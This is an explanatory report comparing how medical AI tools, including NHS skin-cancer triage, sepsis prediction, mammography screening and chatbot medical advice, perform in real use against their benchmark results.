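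The published counts allow a rough correction. DERM cleared about 43 of the 205 benign lesions with a biopsy result. Another 669 lesions had a DERM result but no biopsy, and DERM had proposed discharge for 276 of them. If all 669 were benign, its specificity among all the lesions it assessed was

(43 + 276) / (205 + 669) = 36%.

The true figure could be somewhat higher, because this calculation treats the other 393 unbiopsied lesions as flagged, although DERM may have labelled some as precancers. The same correction would lower sensitivity if some unbiopsied lesions were cancers. Three undetected cancers among the patients sent home would reduce sensitivity from 95.3% to 93.4%.

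DERM's specificity was higher still in other studies. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) gives results from two company-linked studies that did not limit the analysis to biopsied lesions. DERM's specificity was 45.0% in the first, compared with 77.4% for dermatologists who examined the patients, and 73.3% in the second, compared with 71.9% for dermatologists working from images. The studies also differed in their patients, and a trust can ask for thresholds that suit its own service, so no single specificity applies to DERM everywhere.

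### Why a high rule-out rate says little

Skin Analytics often reports DERM's negative predictive value. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives the company's figure as 99.5% for skin cancer. Because most referred lesions are harmless, even a poor test can score well on this measure. If 20 of 1,000 lesions were melanomas, a test that called every lesion harmless would have a negative predictive value of 98% for melanoma.

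| Rule | Melanomas missed | Lesions cleared | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every lesion benign | 20 | 1,000 | 98.0% |
| Flag half of the lesions at random | 10 | 500 | 98.0% |
| Sensitivity 50%, specificity 70% | 10 | 696 | 98.6% |
| Sensitivity 95%, specificity 70% | 1 | 687 | 99.9% |

A test that missed half of the melanomas would have a negative predictive value only 1.3 points lower than one that missed a twentieth. The mix of lesions also affected this measure in the Manchester data, where DERM's negative predictive value was only 85% because the calculation included only the few cleared lesions that a dermatologist found worrying enough to biopsy.

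Stanciuc reports a comparison by Edge Health in which DERM's negative predictive value for melanoma was 99.8% and that of dermatologists seeing patients face to face was 98.9%, at a similar rate of disease. At those values, DERM would miss two melanomas per 1,000 lesions cleared, and the dermatologists would miss 11. This difference would matter if DERM and the dermatologists had assessed similar lesions and the researchers had looked equally hard for melanomas missed by each, but a similar rate of disease does not guarantee either condition.

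In a national service, even a small error rate also affects many people. NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of urgent referrals, which would be about 195,000 of the 650,000 people referred in 2023/24. If 99.5% of them had no skin cancer, in line with the company's figure, about 975 would have one. Many of these cancers would probably be basal cell carcinomas, and dermatologists would miss some cancers too, so the number does not show that patients would be worse off. To find out whether they would be, the NHS would need to compare DERM with the alternative on similar patients.

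### NICE's conditional approval

NICE, which advises the NHS on new treatments and devices, initially recommended more research before wider use of DERM. In May 2025 it instead allowed the NHS to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. Hospitals must monitor DERM's accuracy and arrange the second check for patients with black or brown skin. The company is responsible for organising funding for the new research, while hospitals can pay for DERM itself from their ordinary budgets.

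The company had data on 85,955 lesions, but only 27,747 had been assessed in hospital services by a recent version of DERM and had a final outcome that NICE could use to calculate sensitivity. Among these 27,747, DERM found 97% of cancers and 95% of melanomas. Two studies compared DERM directly with dermatologists. Its sensitivity was 96.0%, compared with 93.8% for face-to-face examination, and 94.0%, compared with 97.0% for teledermatology, in which dermatologists assess patients from photographs.

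NICE found no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than dermatologists, but acknowledged that neither study had tested for equivalence. In the teledermatology study, the 95% confidence interval for DERM's sensitivity ran from 84.7% to 98.1%, so the study could not rule out that DERM missed several times as many cancers as the dermatologists.

NICE found three gaps in the evidence besides the accuracy comparison and the lack of data on darker skin. It did not know how many patients DERM would send to non-urgent clinics instead of home, how many face-to-face appointments it would save compared with teledermatology, or what share of lesions would be eligible. Dermatologists on the committee's expert panel were worried about the number of patients sent to non-urgent clinics. DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion and does not diagnose eczema or psoriasis. A patient with one of these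 conditions might move from the urgent queue to the routine one, which had a backlog of 441,000 in July 2024.

In March 2026, NICE made the accuracy comparison with teledermatology optional. It describes the existing evidence on that comparison as good but indirect. Since then, the main requirements have been data on darker skin and evidence of DERM's effect on services. The company must collect data both with and without a second read. NICE suggests comparing hospitals that use DERM with similar ones that do not, or the same hospital before and after it starts using DERM.

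These designs are well suited to measuring workload, and they could also show whether DERM delays diagnosis. But if the accuracy comparison is optional, NICE may learn in 2028 how many appointments DERM saves, but not precisely how many more or fewer cancers it misses than the dermatologists it replaces.

### Whether to remove the second reader

NHS England recommends that a hospital consider starting with a second read and move to autonomous use, in which DERM discharges patients by itself, "once there is local confidence in implementation practices". Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* interprets this as confidence that staff take good pictures and apply the exclusions correctly. A hospital could check both fairly quickly, but checking DERM's accuracy would take much longer because missed cancers are rare. If a second reader checked 300 discharges and found no cancer,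 the hospital could rule out only a miss rate above about 1%, twice the rate the company reports.

Skin Analytics' main argument for autonomous use is that there are too few dermatologists. In NICE's consultation on its draft guidance, the company pointed out that about a quarter of consultant dermatology posts were vacant, and that one in three melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas is found in patients on non-urgent waiting lists. Teledermatology saves face-to-face appointments, but a dermatologist still has to look at each picture. NHS England made the same point and argued that only automated AI can reduce the work of first assessments. On this view, a second read uses up the time DERM was meant to save, and the resulting delays harm patients who are not counted in accuracy studies.

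The data from Birmingham and West Suffolk support part of this argument. DERM proposed discharging 3,344 patients, but the second reader agreed with discharging only 2,027. Hospital dermatologists later discharged another 476 whom the second reader had referred to them.

Skin Analytics calculates that a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would save about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments by dropping the second read. NICE cites an estimate that a second read would raise sensitivity from 95% to around 98%. If 6% of the 10,000 patients have cancer and a quarter of the cancers are in lesions that DERM cannot assess, the second read would catch about 14 more cancers. Each additional cancer caught would therefore require roughly £4,400 and 67 dermatologist appointments.

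Whether using those appointments is worthwhile depends on the type of cancer and on who would otherwise get them. It might well be worthwhile for an early melanoma, but the time might do more good elsewhere if the cancer is a small basal cell carcinoma that the patient would come back with six months later. The estimate also assumes that the second reader works as well in routine use as it did in the data behind the 98% figure.

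Cost estimates don't account for some patients' doubts about autonomous use. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face assessment and worried that people would not trust an all-clear from an algorithm alone. If many patients went back to their GPs, the NHS would lose some of the time it had saved.

The NHS is expanding DERM before the three years end. In October 2026, Skin Analytics announced that all 18 trusts in the NHS's South East region, which covers another nine million people, would start using it that autumn. Stanciuc reports that 25 trusts in England already used it. The company estimates from modelling that the region could discharge up to a third of urgent referrals early, but elsewhere in the same announcement it puts the figure at up to 40%. Manchester, which used a second read, discharged 22% early.

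### Skin apps for the public

Consumer apps have a much weaker record than DERM. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020) found only nine studies, covering six apps. Clinicians, not members of the public, had usually chosen the lesions and taken the photographs. One app, SkinScan, missed all five melanomas in a study of 15 lesions. SkinVision, the best studied, had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78% for cancers and precancers. If 30 of 1,000 lesions were cancers or precancers, the app would miss six and raise 213 false alarms.

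Jahn, Navarini and colleagues (2022), in *Over-Detection of Melanoma-Suspect Lesions by a CE-Certified Smartphone App*, tested SkinVision on 1,204 pigmented lesions from 114 patients at high risk of melanoma or with a history of it. One reference standard was biopsy results. The other, for lesions without a biopsy, was the combined judgement of dermatologists and two body-scanning systems. Depending on the standard, the app's sensitivity ranged from 41.3% to 83.3% and its specificity from 60.0% to 82.9%. An accuracy figure can therefore depend heavily on how researchers establish the right answer, even for the same app and group of patients.

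The 2023 paper on DERM cites an analysis of 43 apps whose average sensitivity for melanoma was 28%. *From ABCD to AI* (2026) says that apps claiming 95% sensitivity in retrospective tests commonly struggle to reach 80% when the public uses them. A person at home may have poor light and a shaky hand, and must also decide which moles to photograph.

Newer devices have been tested more strictly, though mostly with health workers using them. *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* (2025) describes DermaSensor, a handheld device that American regulators authorised in 2024 for primary care doctors. It analyses how the skin scatters light instead of taking a photograph. Its sensitivity was 95.5%, but its specificity was only 20.7% to 32.5% on lesions that clinicians already found suspicious. This specificity is close to DERM's 21% on biopsied lesions, and for a similar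 reason, as most of the easy benign lesions were absent.

In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced that a new product, DERM Zero, had been certified for autonomous skin cancer assessment with a standard smartphone. The NHS results for DERM come from trained staff who used a dermoscopic lens, and DERM's rules exclude ordinary photographs. Those results therefore provide little evidence of how well DERM Zero would work for someone at home. Measuring that would require a new study of home users.

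### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease shows that an accurate algorithm can run into problems in use because of conditions in the clinic. In 2019, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues published a retrospective test of the system on images from Thailand's national screening programme. The system detected 97% of cases that needed referral, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders. Its specificity was 96%, compared with 98% for the graders.

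*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is an observational study of nurses using the system in Thai clinics. The system rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Few clinics had a room that staff could darken properly, and nurses had little time to retake pictures. The protocol required patients with rejected images to see a specialist, even when a nurse thought the picture looked normal. Some patients lost a day's work because they had to travel to another hospital. Slow internet connections also delayed screening, because nurses had to upload each picture to a remote server.

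Rejected images can greatly reduce a system's specificity in use. Suppose a system rejects the images of 21% of healthy patients, refers all of those patients to a specialist, and clears 96% of the rest. Only 0.79 × 0.96 = 76% of healthy patients would then avoid a referral. The retrospective test could not have measured this effect because the researchers had left out images that nobody could grade.

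The researchers and clinics adjusted the procedure, for example by having specialists review rejected images before deciding whether the patient needed to travel. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) then reported on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who reviewed the images. Specificity was 95.4% for the system and 95.5% for the specialists.

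The benchmark correctly predicted that the system would be more sensitive than human graders, though its lead shrank from 23 percentage points to seven in the later study. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later study used more specialised graders and counted a more severe form of the disease. The system kept its lead under a demanding condition, since patients received its result while they were still at the clinic. By comparison, few of the skin cancer algorithms have kept a lead over specialists in live use.

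### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic sepsis model was less accurate in use than advertised. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from the record every few minutes and alerts staff when the risk passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and Epic told them to expect an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

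*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and at a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and about one in eight of those flagged had sepsis. Its negative predictive value was 95%, only slightly above the 93% that a model with no alerts would have scored.

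Part of the gap came from what counted as a correct prediction. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood tests and antibiotics, and these orders enter the record that the model uses. A model can therefore score well by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which is of little use to that doctor. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured this effect at the same university. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they included predictions from the whole hospital stay and 0.62 when they included only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The AUC was close to 0.5 when they included only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. The skin cancer algorithms that learned to recognise surgical ink used doctors' suspicions in a similar way.

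A model this weak may still help in some settings. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomised 598 emergency patients in Cleveland, so that staff saw the model's alerts for only about half of them. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. In this hospital, the alerts also went to pharmacists, who could prompt the doctors to act.

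Epic revised the model in 2022. Casey Ross of the health news site STAT reported that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should reduce the mismatch that Wong and colleagues found. But two hospitals with the same product may then have models that differ in accuracy, so each has to test its own.

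## Trials of clinicians working with AI

Although the weak sepsis model helped patients in Cleveland, an accurate algorithm can fail to help because doctors may ignore it or follow it when it is wrong. It also cannot help with cases they would have got right anyway.

Suppose a doctor working alone is right in a share *a* of cases. Advice from an algorithm corrects a share *c* of the doctor's wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. The doctor's accuracy with advice is then

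*a* + (1 − *a*)*c* − *as*.

If the AI's advice corrects 30% of a doctor's wrong answers (*c*) and turns 5% of the right ones wrong (*s*), a doctor who starts at 60% accuracy rises to 69%, but one who starts at 90% falls to 88.5%. The rates are the same for both, but the better doctor has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to lose. The algorithm's accuracy affects the result only through *c* and *s*, which also depend on how the software presents its advice and how much doctors trust it.

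### Advice on stored images

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020) reports an online experiment, led by Tschandl and Rinner, with 302 participants from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists. The participants diagnosed images from the 2018 ISIC challenge, first alone and then with help from a neural network. The images came in batches, with four from each of the seven categories, and the network's average accuracy across those categories was 77.7%.

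When the network gave a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, the participants' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Accuracy did not improve when they saw only a probability of cancer, or a set of similar images with known diagnoses. A probability of cancer does not help distinguish a mole from a blood-vessel lesion. The similar images took more than three times as long to use as the list of probabilities, and participants increasingly ignored them. The same network produced all three kinds of help, so its accuracy alone did not determine whether it was useful.

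The researchers then gave 155 participants some deliberately wrong advice. Where the network favoured the correct diagnosis, they altered its probabilities to favour a random incorrect one. Ordinary advice raised accuracy by a median of 9.5 percentage points, while the altered advice lowered it by 6.3. Experts were misled too. The participants still rejected most of the wrong advice; had they always followed it, they would have got none of those images right. A test of the algorithm alone would not reveal this harm, because it counts an error the same whether or not a doctor would have been right without the advice.

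Doctors also reject good advice. Maron and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, asked 12 dermatologists to distinguish melanomas from moles and told them how well a neural network performed on the task. With the network's advice, their accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, but the network alone reached 81.9%, so they would have done better by always following its advice.

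*Man, Machine, or Both?*, a 2026 commentary, cites Tschandl and Rinner's experiment as evidence that doctors and AI together outperform either alone. The results support this only for groups of doctors. An individual with the AI's advice was about as accurate as the AI alone. Pooling many people's answers with the AI's probabilities did beat the AI, by 81.0% to 76.9%, but a clinic could rarely do this for a single mole. In the reader study in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, 41 clinicians with PanDerm's help also did about as well as the AI alone, reaching 80% compared with PanDerm's 81%.

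### Trials with patients

Kim, Na and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting the accuracy of trainee doctors in diagnosing skin lesions*, tested ModelDerm on 285 cases at two Korean hospitals. Dermatology trainees and interns examined each patient and made a diagnosis. In 144 cases, they then uploaded a photograph to ModelDerm and could change their diagnosis. Their accuracy in these cases rose from 46.5% to 58.3%. In the other 141 cases, they looked at their photographs again without ModelDerm, and their accuracy rose from 46.1% to 51.8%.

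The difference between the two groups' final results could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). The AI group also had more of the inexperienced interns, so the groups were not fully comparable. Without the unaided group, ModelDerm would have seemed to cause the whole 12-point gain, though about half of it may have come from taking a second look.

With ModelDerm's advice, the trainees corrected 29 of their 77 wrong answers and spoiled 12 of their 67 right ones. In the formula above, that makes *c* about 38% and *s* about 18%. A doctor with the same *c* and *s* would gain nothing from the advice if their starting accuracy were

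*c* / (*c* + *s*) = 68%.

The hospitals' attending dermatologists were 62% accurate, so the advice would have helped them little unless they were better than the trainees at judging when to trust ModelDerm. The advice also did not help the trainees find more cancers. Their first diagnosis was a cancer for 18 of the 23 malignant lesions before they saw the advice and for 17 afterwards.

The group then ran a trial at one of the hospitals, randomly assigning patients with suspicious lesions to examination with or without ModelDerm's help (Han et al., 2022, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skin Neoplasms*). Over 576 cases, the eight trainees were right 53.9% of the time with ModelDerm and 43.8% without it (p = 0.019).

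All of the benefit came from the four trainees from outside dermatology, whose accuracy was 54.7% with ModelDerm and 30.7% without. Going by the totals, the four dermatology residents were right about 53% of the time with it and 57% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When ModelDerm's top three suggestions were all wrong, the trainees' accuracy fell by 12.2%. Altered advice had a similar effect in Tschandl and Rinner's experiment, but here the algorithm made the errors itself and the patients were real.

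*Augmented Intelligence in Diagnosing Skin Lesions Suspected of Skin Neoplasms and Onychomycosis* (Kim, 2022), a doctoral thesis by a member of the group, reports that the trainees' first-choice accuracy did not improve in their first ten cases with ModelDerm but did in later ones. A short trial could therefore miss a real benefit. The effect ranged from a loss of 5 percentage points for one resident to a gain of 41 for one intern, so a trial with eight other trainees might have had quite a different result. Sensitivity for cancer was 84.2% with ModelDerm and 75.6% without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.48). ModelDerm may also have performed better at this hospital than it would elsewhere, because the hospital had supplied some of its training images.

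In both Korean studies, the trainees with AI were more accurate than the algorithm alone, at about 58% versus 54% in the first and 53% versus 49% in the second. The differences are small but plausible, because the trainees had also examined the patients, whereas participants in the experiments on stored images saw only what the network had seen.

Specialists gained more from AI in a 2023 study by Winkler's group, *Assessment of Diagnostic Performance of Dermatologists Cooperating With a Convolutional Neural Network*. Twenty-two dermatologists examined 188 patients, rated 228 suspicious lesions and then reconsidered their ratings after seeing Moleanalyzer Pro's scores.

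| | Melanomas recognised, of 38 | Moles cleared, of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists alone | 32 | 137 |
| Moleanalyzer Pro alone | 31 | 169 |
| Dermatologists with Moleanalyzer Pro | 38 | 159 |

The dermatologists' sensitivity rose from 84.2% to 100%, and their specificity from 72.1% to 83.7%. Unnecessary removals of moles fell from 104 to 84. (Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues give the assisted sensitivity as 91.9% in their text, but their own chart counts 38 of 38 melanomas and gives 91.9% as the balanced accuracy.)

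Working with the algorithm, the dermatologists recognised all 38 melanomas, the best result in the field. This took unusually good judgement, because they had to correct their own six misses without accepting any of the algorithm's seven. A larger study would probably find some misses, since the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 90.8%. The study also had no group of dermatologists who re-examined the lesions without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

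### Novices, experts and the public

*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 12 studies and pooled ten of them. Overall, AI assistance raised clinicians' sensitivity from 74.8% to 81.1% and their specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. The table gives the results by clinicians' experience.

| | Sensitivity without and with AI | Specificity without and with AI |
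|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 81.8% → 86.5% | 79.2% → 87.2% |
| Residents and interns | 77.8% → 85.4% | 80.1% → 87.6% |
| Other clinicians and medical students | 66.3% → 79.3% | 70.1% → 80.9% |

The clinicians in the last row did about as well with AI as dermatologists did without it. If 100 of 1,000 lesions were malignant, AI would increase the number of cancers these clinicians found from about 66 to 79 and reduce their false alarms from about 269 to 172. That would be a large benefit for a service with few dermatologists. But eight of the 12 studies were reader sessions with stored images, and only three of the 10 pooled studies took place in clinics. The review did not pool the clinical studies separately, so its results don't show how much of the benefit remains with real patients.

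Less experienced clinicians gained more in both settings. Using PanDerm raised accuracy by 17% for clinicians of low competence, 12% for those of medium competence and 6% for the most competent. The least experienced dermatologists in Winkler's study also improved most.

Experts can still benefit from AI advice if they use it selectively. In Tschandl and Rinner's experiment, experts gained 13.4 percentage points on images where they were unsure and nothing where they were confident. The researchers suggest that confident experts should ignore the AI. That rule may work less well for other doctors. The researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered, and a novice's quick answer is less likely to be right. The least experienced participants also tended to accept advice that contradicted their own answer, even when they were confident.

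Doctors can also learn something from an algorithm that they can use without it. Tschandl and Rinner's team noticed that the network gave unusual weight to the surrounding skin when it diagnosed actinic keratosis, a lesion caused by sun damage. They told 189 medical students to look for sun damage around the lesion, and the students' accuracy on pigmented actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. A doctor who learns a clue this way does not risk following a wrong answer from the software.

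Average gains can also hide differences between patients. In the experiment by Groh's team, AI advice widened the gap between primary-care physicians' accuracy on light skin and their accuracy on dark skin.

A 2026 study tested whether AI helps the public identify skin conditions from photographs. It randomised 2,345 Americans who had recently looked for information about a skin problem (Practical Dermatology, *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study*, 2026). Lutton (2026) reports that 7.9% of answers were correct with an ordinary web search and 22.8% with an AI tool. A third group, using a similar tool that secretly showed suggestions from a panel of dermatologists, got 36.2% right. Better suggestions would help, but people may still fail to pick out the right one. The AI tool did little to improve their decisions about what to do next, which matter more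 to a patient than the name of the condition.

People who choose to use an app may also differ from those who do not. MDedge describes a Dutch comparison of 18,960 SkinVision users with 56,880 non-users. Users were more likely to be diagnosed with skin cancer or precancer, but also with a harmless mole or growth. Researcher Marlies Wakkee said some users were simply very worried about their skin. Her team followed this with a randomised trial, SPOT, which can separate the effect of the app from the characteristics of the people who choose it.

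A randomised trial of general practitioners using Dermalyser, an AI tool for detecting skin cancer, is also under way. FindATrial's *AI decision support for detecting skin cancer in primary care* lists a planned enrolment of 3,000 patients. DecenTrialz describes about 30 health centres in Sweden, Germany, Scotland, the Netherlands and Australia, each randomised to use the tool or work as usual. Randomising whole centres keeps doctors from applying what they learned from the tool to patients in the comparison group.

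### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening provides stronger evidence that AI can improve a medical service. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which AI scored each mammogram for risk. According to Lund University, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the AI also marked suspicious areas for them to check.

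*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis. The table combines their results with the detection figures in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

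| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers, without a significant increase in false positives, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. That reduction implies that only about one in eight examinations had a second reader.

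Interval cancers are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. They make up around 30% of cancers in screened women and have a relatively poor prognosis, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. A rise in interval cancers would have suggested that the single readings were missing dangerous tumours.

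The researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20% higher with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore narrowly met its target but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless reports that the trial achieved a 12% reduction.

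The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The researchers counted a cancer as missed only if it appeared as an interval cancer, so finding more cancers at screening raised sensitivity even without a fall in interval cancers. This accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. The rest comes from the lower rate of interval cancers, which could be due to chance. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but led to only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at the next screening or later, or not at all.

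The expert panel thinks they represent a real benefit, because most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but some small tumours would never have caused harm. Results from later screening rounds would help to distinguish these from dangerous cancers caught early.

Retrospective tests correctly suggested that the AI could recognise many cancers, but they poorly predicted how many interval cancers it would prevent. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the version used in MASAI gave its highest score to the mammograms of 45% of Norwegian women who later had an interval cancer. If radiologists had acted on every such score, interval cancers might have fallen by nearly half, more than the 35% reduction at the favourable end of MASAI's confidence interval.

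The AI gave high scores to far more women than had cancer, so the radiologist also has to find something suspicious in the right place before calling a woman back. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) therefore checked both whether the AI's score was high and whether it had located the cancer.

### Why the promise held in breast screening

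One likely reason MASAI succeeded is that the AI had a defined role. Its risk score determined how many radiologists would read an examination, whereas in the skin studies each doctor decided what to do with the AI's advice. The trial compared standard double reading with using AI both to assign readers and to mark suspicious areas. Every woman in the AI group had both, so the trial cannot separate their benefits.

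*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. The AI could then send an examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This performed better than conventional reading, which suggests that MASAI's arrangement is not essential, though nobody has randomised women between the two arrangements.

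Standard equipment is another plausible explanation. Trained staff take the same views of each breast on dedicated machines, while skin photographs can vary in distance, angle and lighting. In the Norwegian study, several AI systems had nearly identical AUCs, from 0.921 to 0.928, on data from the same national programme, which is consistent with standard images making performance more predictable. But the study compared different algorithms in one programme, and a direct test would compare the same algorithm on standard and varied images.

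The screening population is also more stable than the patients in a skin clinic. The Swedish programme invites women at regular intervals, whether or not a doctor suspects cancer, so the mix of cases depends less on whom doctors choose to test. The expert panel cites non-randomised studies of other screening programmes in which AI increased detection by 17% and 18%. These studies suggest that the benefit extends beyond the MASAI sites, but they do not show that a stable population is the reason, because the programmes also share standard equipment and trained readers.

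## Capability evaluations of frontier models compared with results in use

The AI in the Swedish mammography trial had a narrow task and standard images, and trained radiologists acted on its output. A general-purpose model may advise a worried parent in one conversation and fix an engineer's program in the next, and its developer cannot know who will use it or for what. The questions from the skin studies also apply to frontier models: whether a model performs as well in use as on a test, whether one that outperforms people on a test also does so in use, and whether the model that ranks higher on a test is also more useful. The answers have differed sharply between medicine, software and mathematics.

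### Medical advice for the public

Large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether the public can use that medical knowledge. Between August and October 2024, they gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

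| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's answer includes one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

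On average, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they received the full scenario, and in 69% when a participant described it. Missing information seems to explain much of this drop. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant added more symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

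Participants' written answers included a relevant condition about half as often as their conversations with the models did. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants would have done almost as well by picking from the suggestions at random, since only 39% of the conditions they listed were correct.

The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants using a model, and did so in a little under half of their answers. The models alone scored about 50 percentage points higher than the control group, while the people using them scored about 13 points lower. Part of the models' lead may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any condition on the list was relevant. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed several had more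 chances to be correct. The choice of care does not have this problem, because everyone picked one of five options. On that measure, the models' lead over their users was much smaller, and participants with and without a model chose about equally well.

The ranking of the models may not have carried over either. Of the three, Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions when tested alone and the best in conversation, though the differences in conversation were small enough to be due to chance.

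Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users answered that scenario correctly. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. With only ten scenarios, the study could have missed a modest correlation between simulated and human results, but a developer who relied on the simulation would have expected users to do much better than they did.

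All three models are now old, and the participants were not ill. Newer models may ask better questions, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will help real users. The public can get some benefit from AI advice: in the study of skin photographs that Lutton reported, people named the condition correctly more often with an AI tool than with a web search. That tool may have helped more partly because a photograph does not depend on the user knowing which symptoms to mention.

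### The same model in Kenyan clinics

GPT-4o was more useful when it checked the work of trained staff. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Clinical officers, who provide most primary care in Kenya, have three years of academic training and a year's internship. As they typed their notes, a tool called AI Consult sent the notes to GPT-4o, which returned a green, yellow or red signal. Officers could ignore a yellow signal but had to open and acknowledge a red one before continuing.

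Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers with the tool. Based on the reported figures, diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from 55% to 48%. The estimated benefit was larger when language models graded the same visits, with 22% fewer treatment errors under GPT-4.1's grading, so automatic grading alone would have overstated the improvement.

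The design avoided both problems that Bean and colleagues found, because a trained officer chose which facts to record and a red signal was hard to overlook. Penda adopted it after officers used an earlier version, which they had to open themselves, in only about 60% of visits. Staff also had to adjust the threshold for red signals, because clinicians started to ignore the tool when there were too many.

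Staff of Penda and OpenAI ran that study and measured errors from the notes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of the tool at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. The model was still GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026).

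Expert reviewers again preferred the notes of officers with the tool. The odds that they judged an entry appropriate were 74% higher with the tool for the recorded diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. But treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher).

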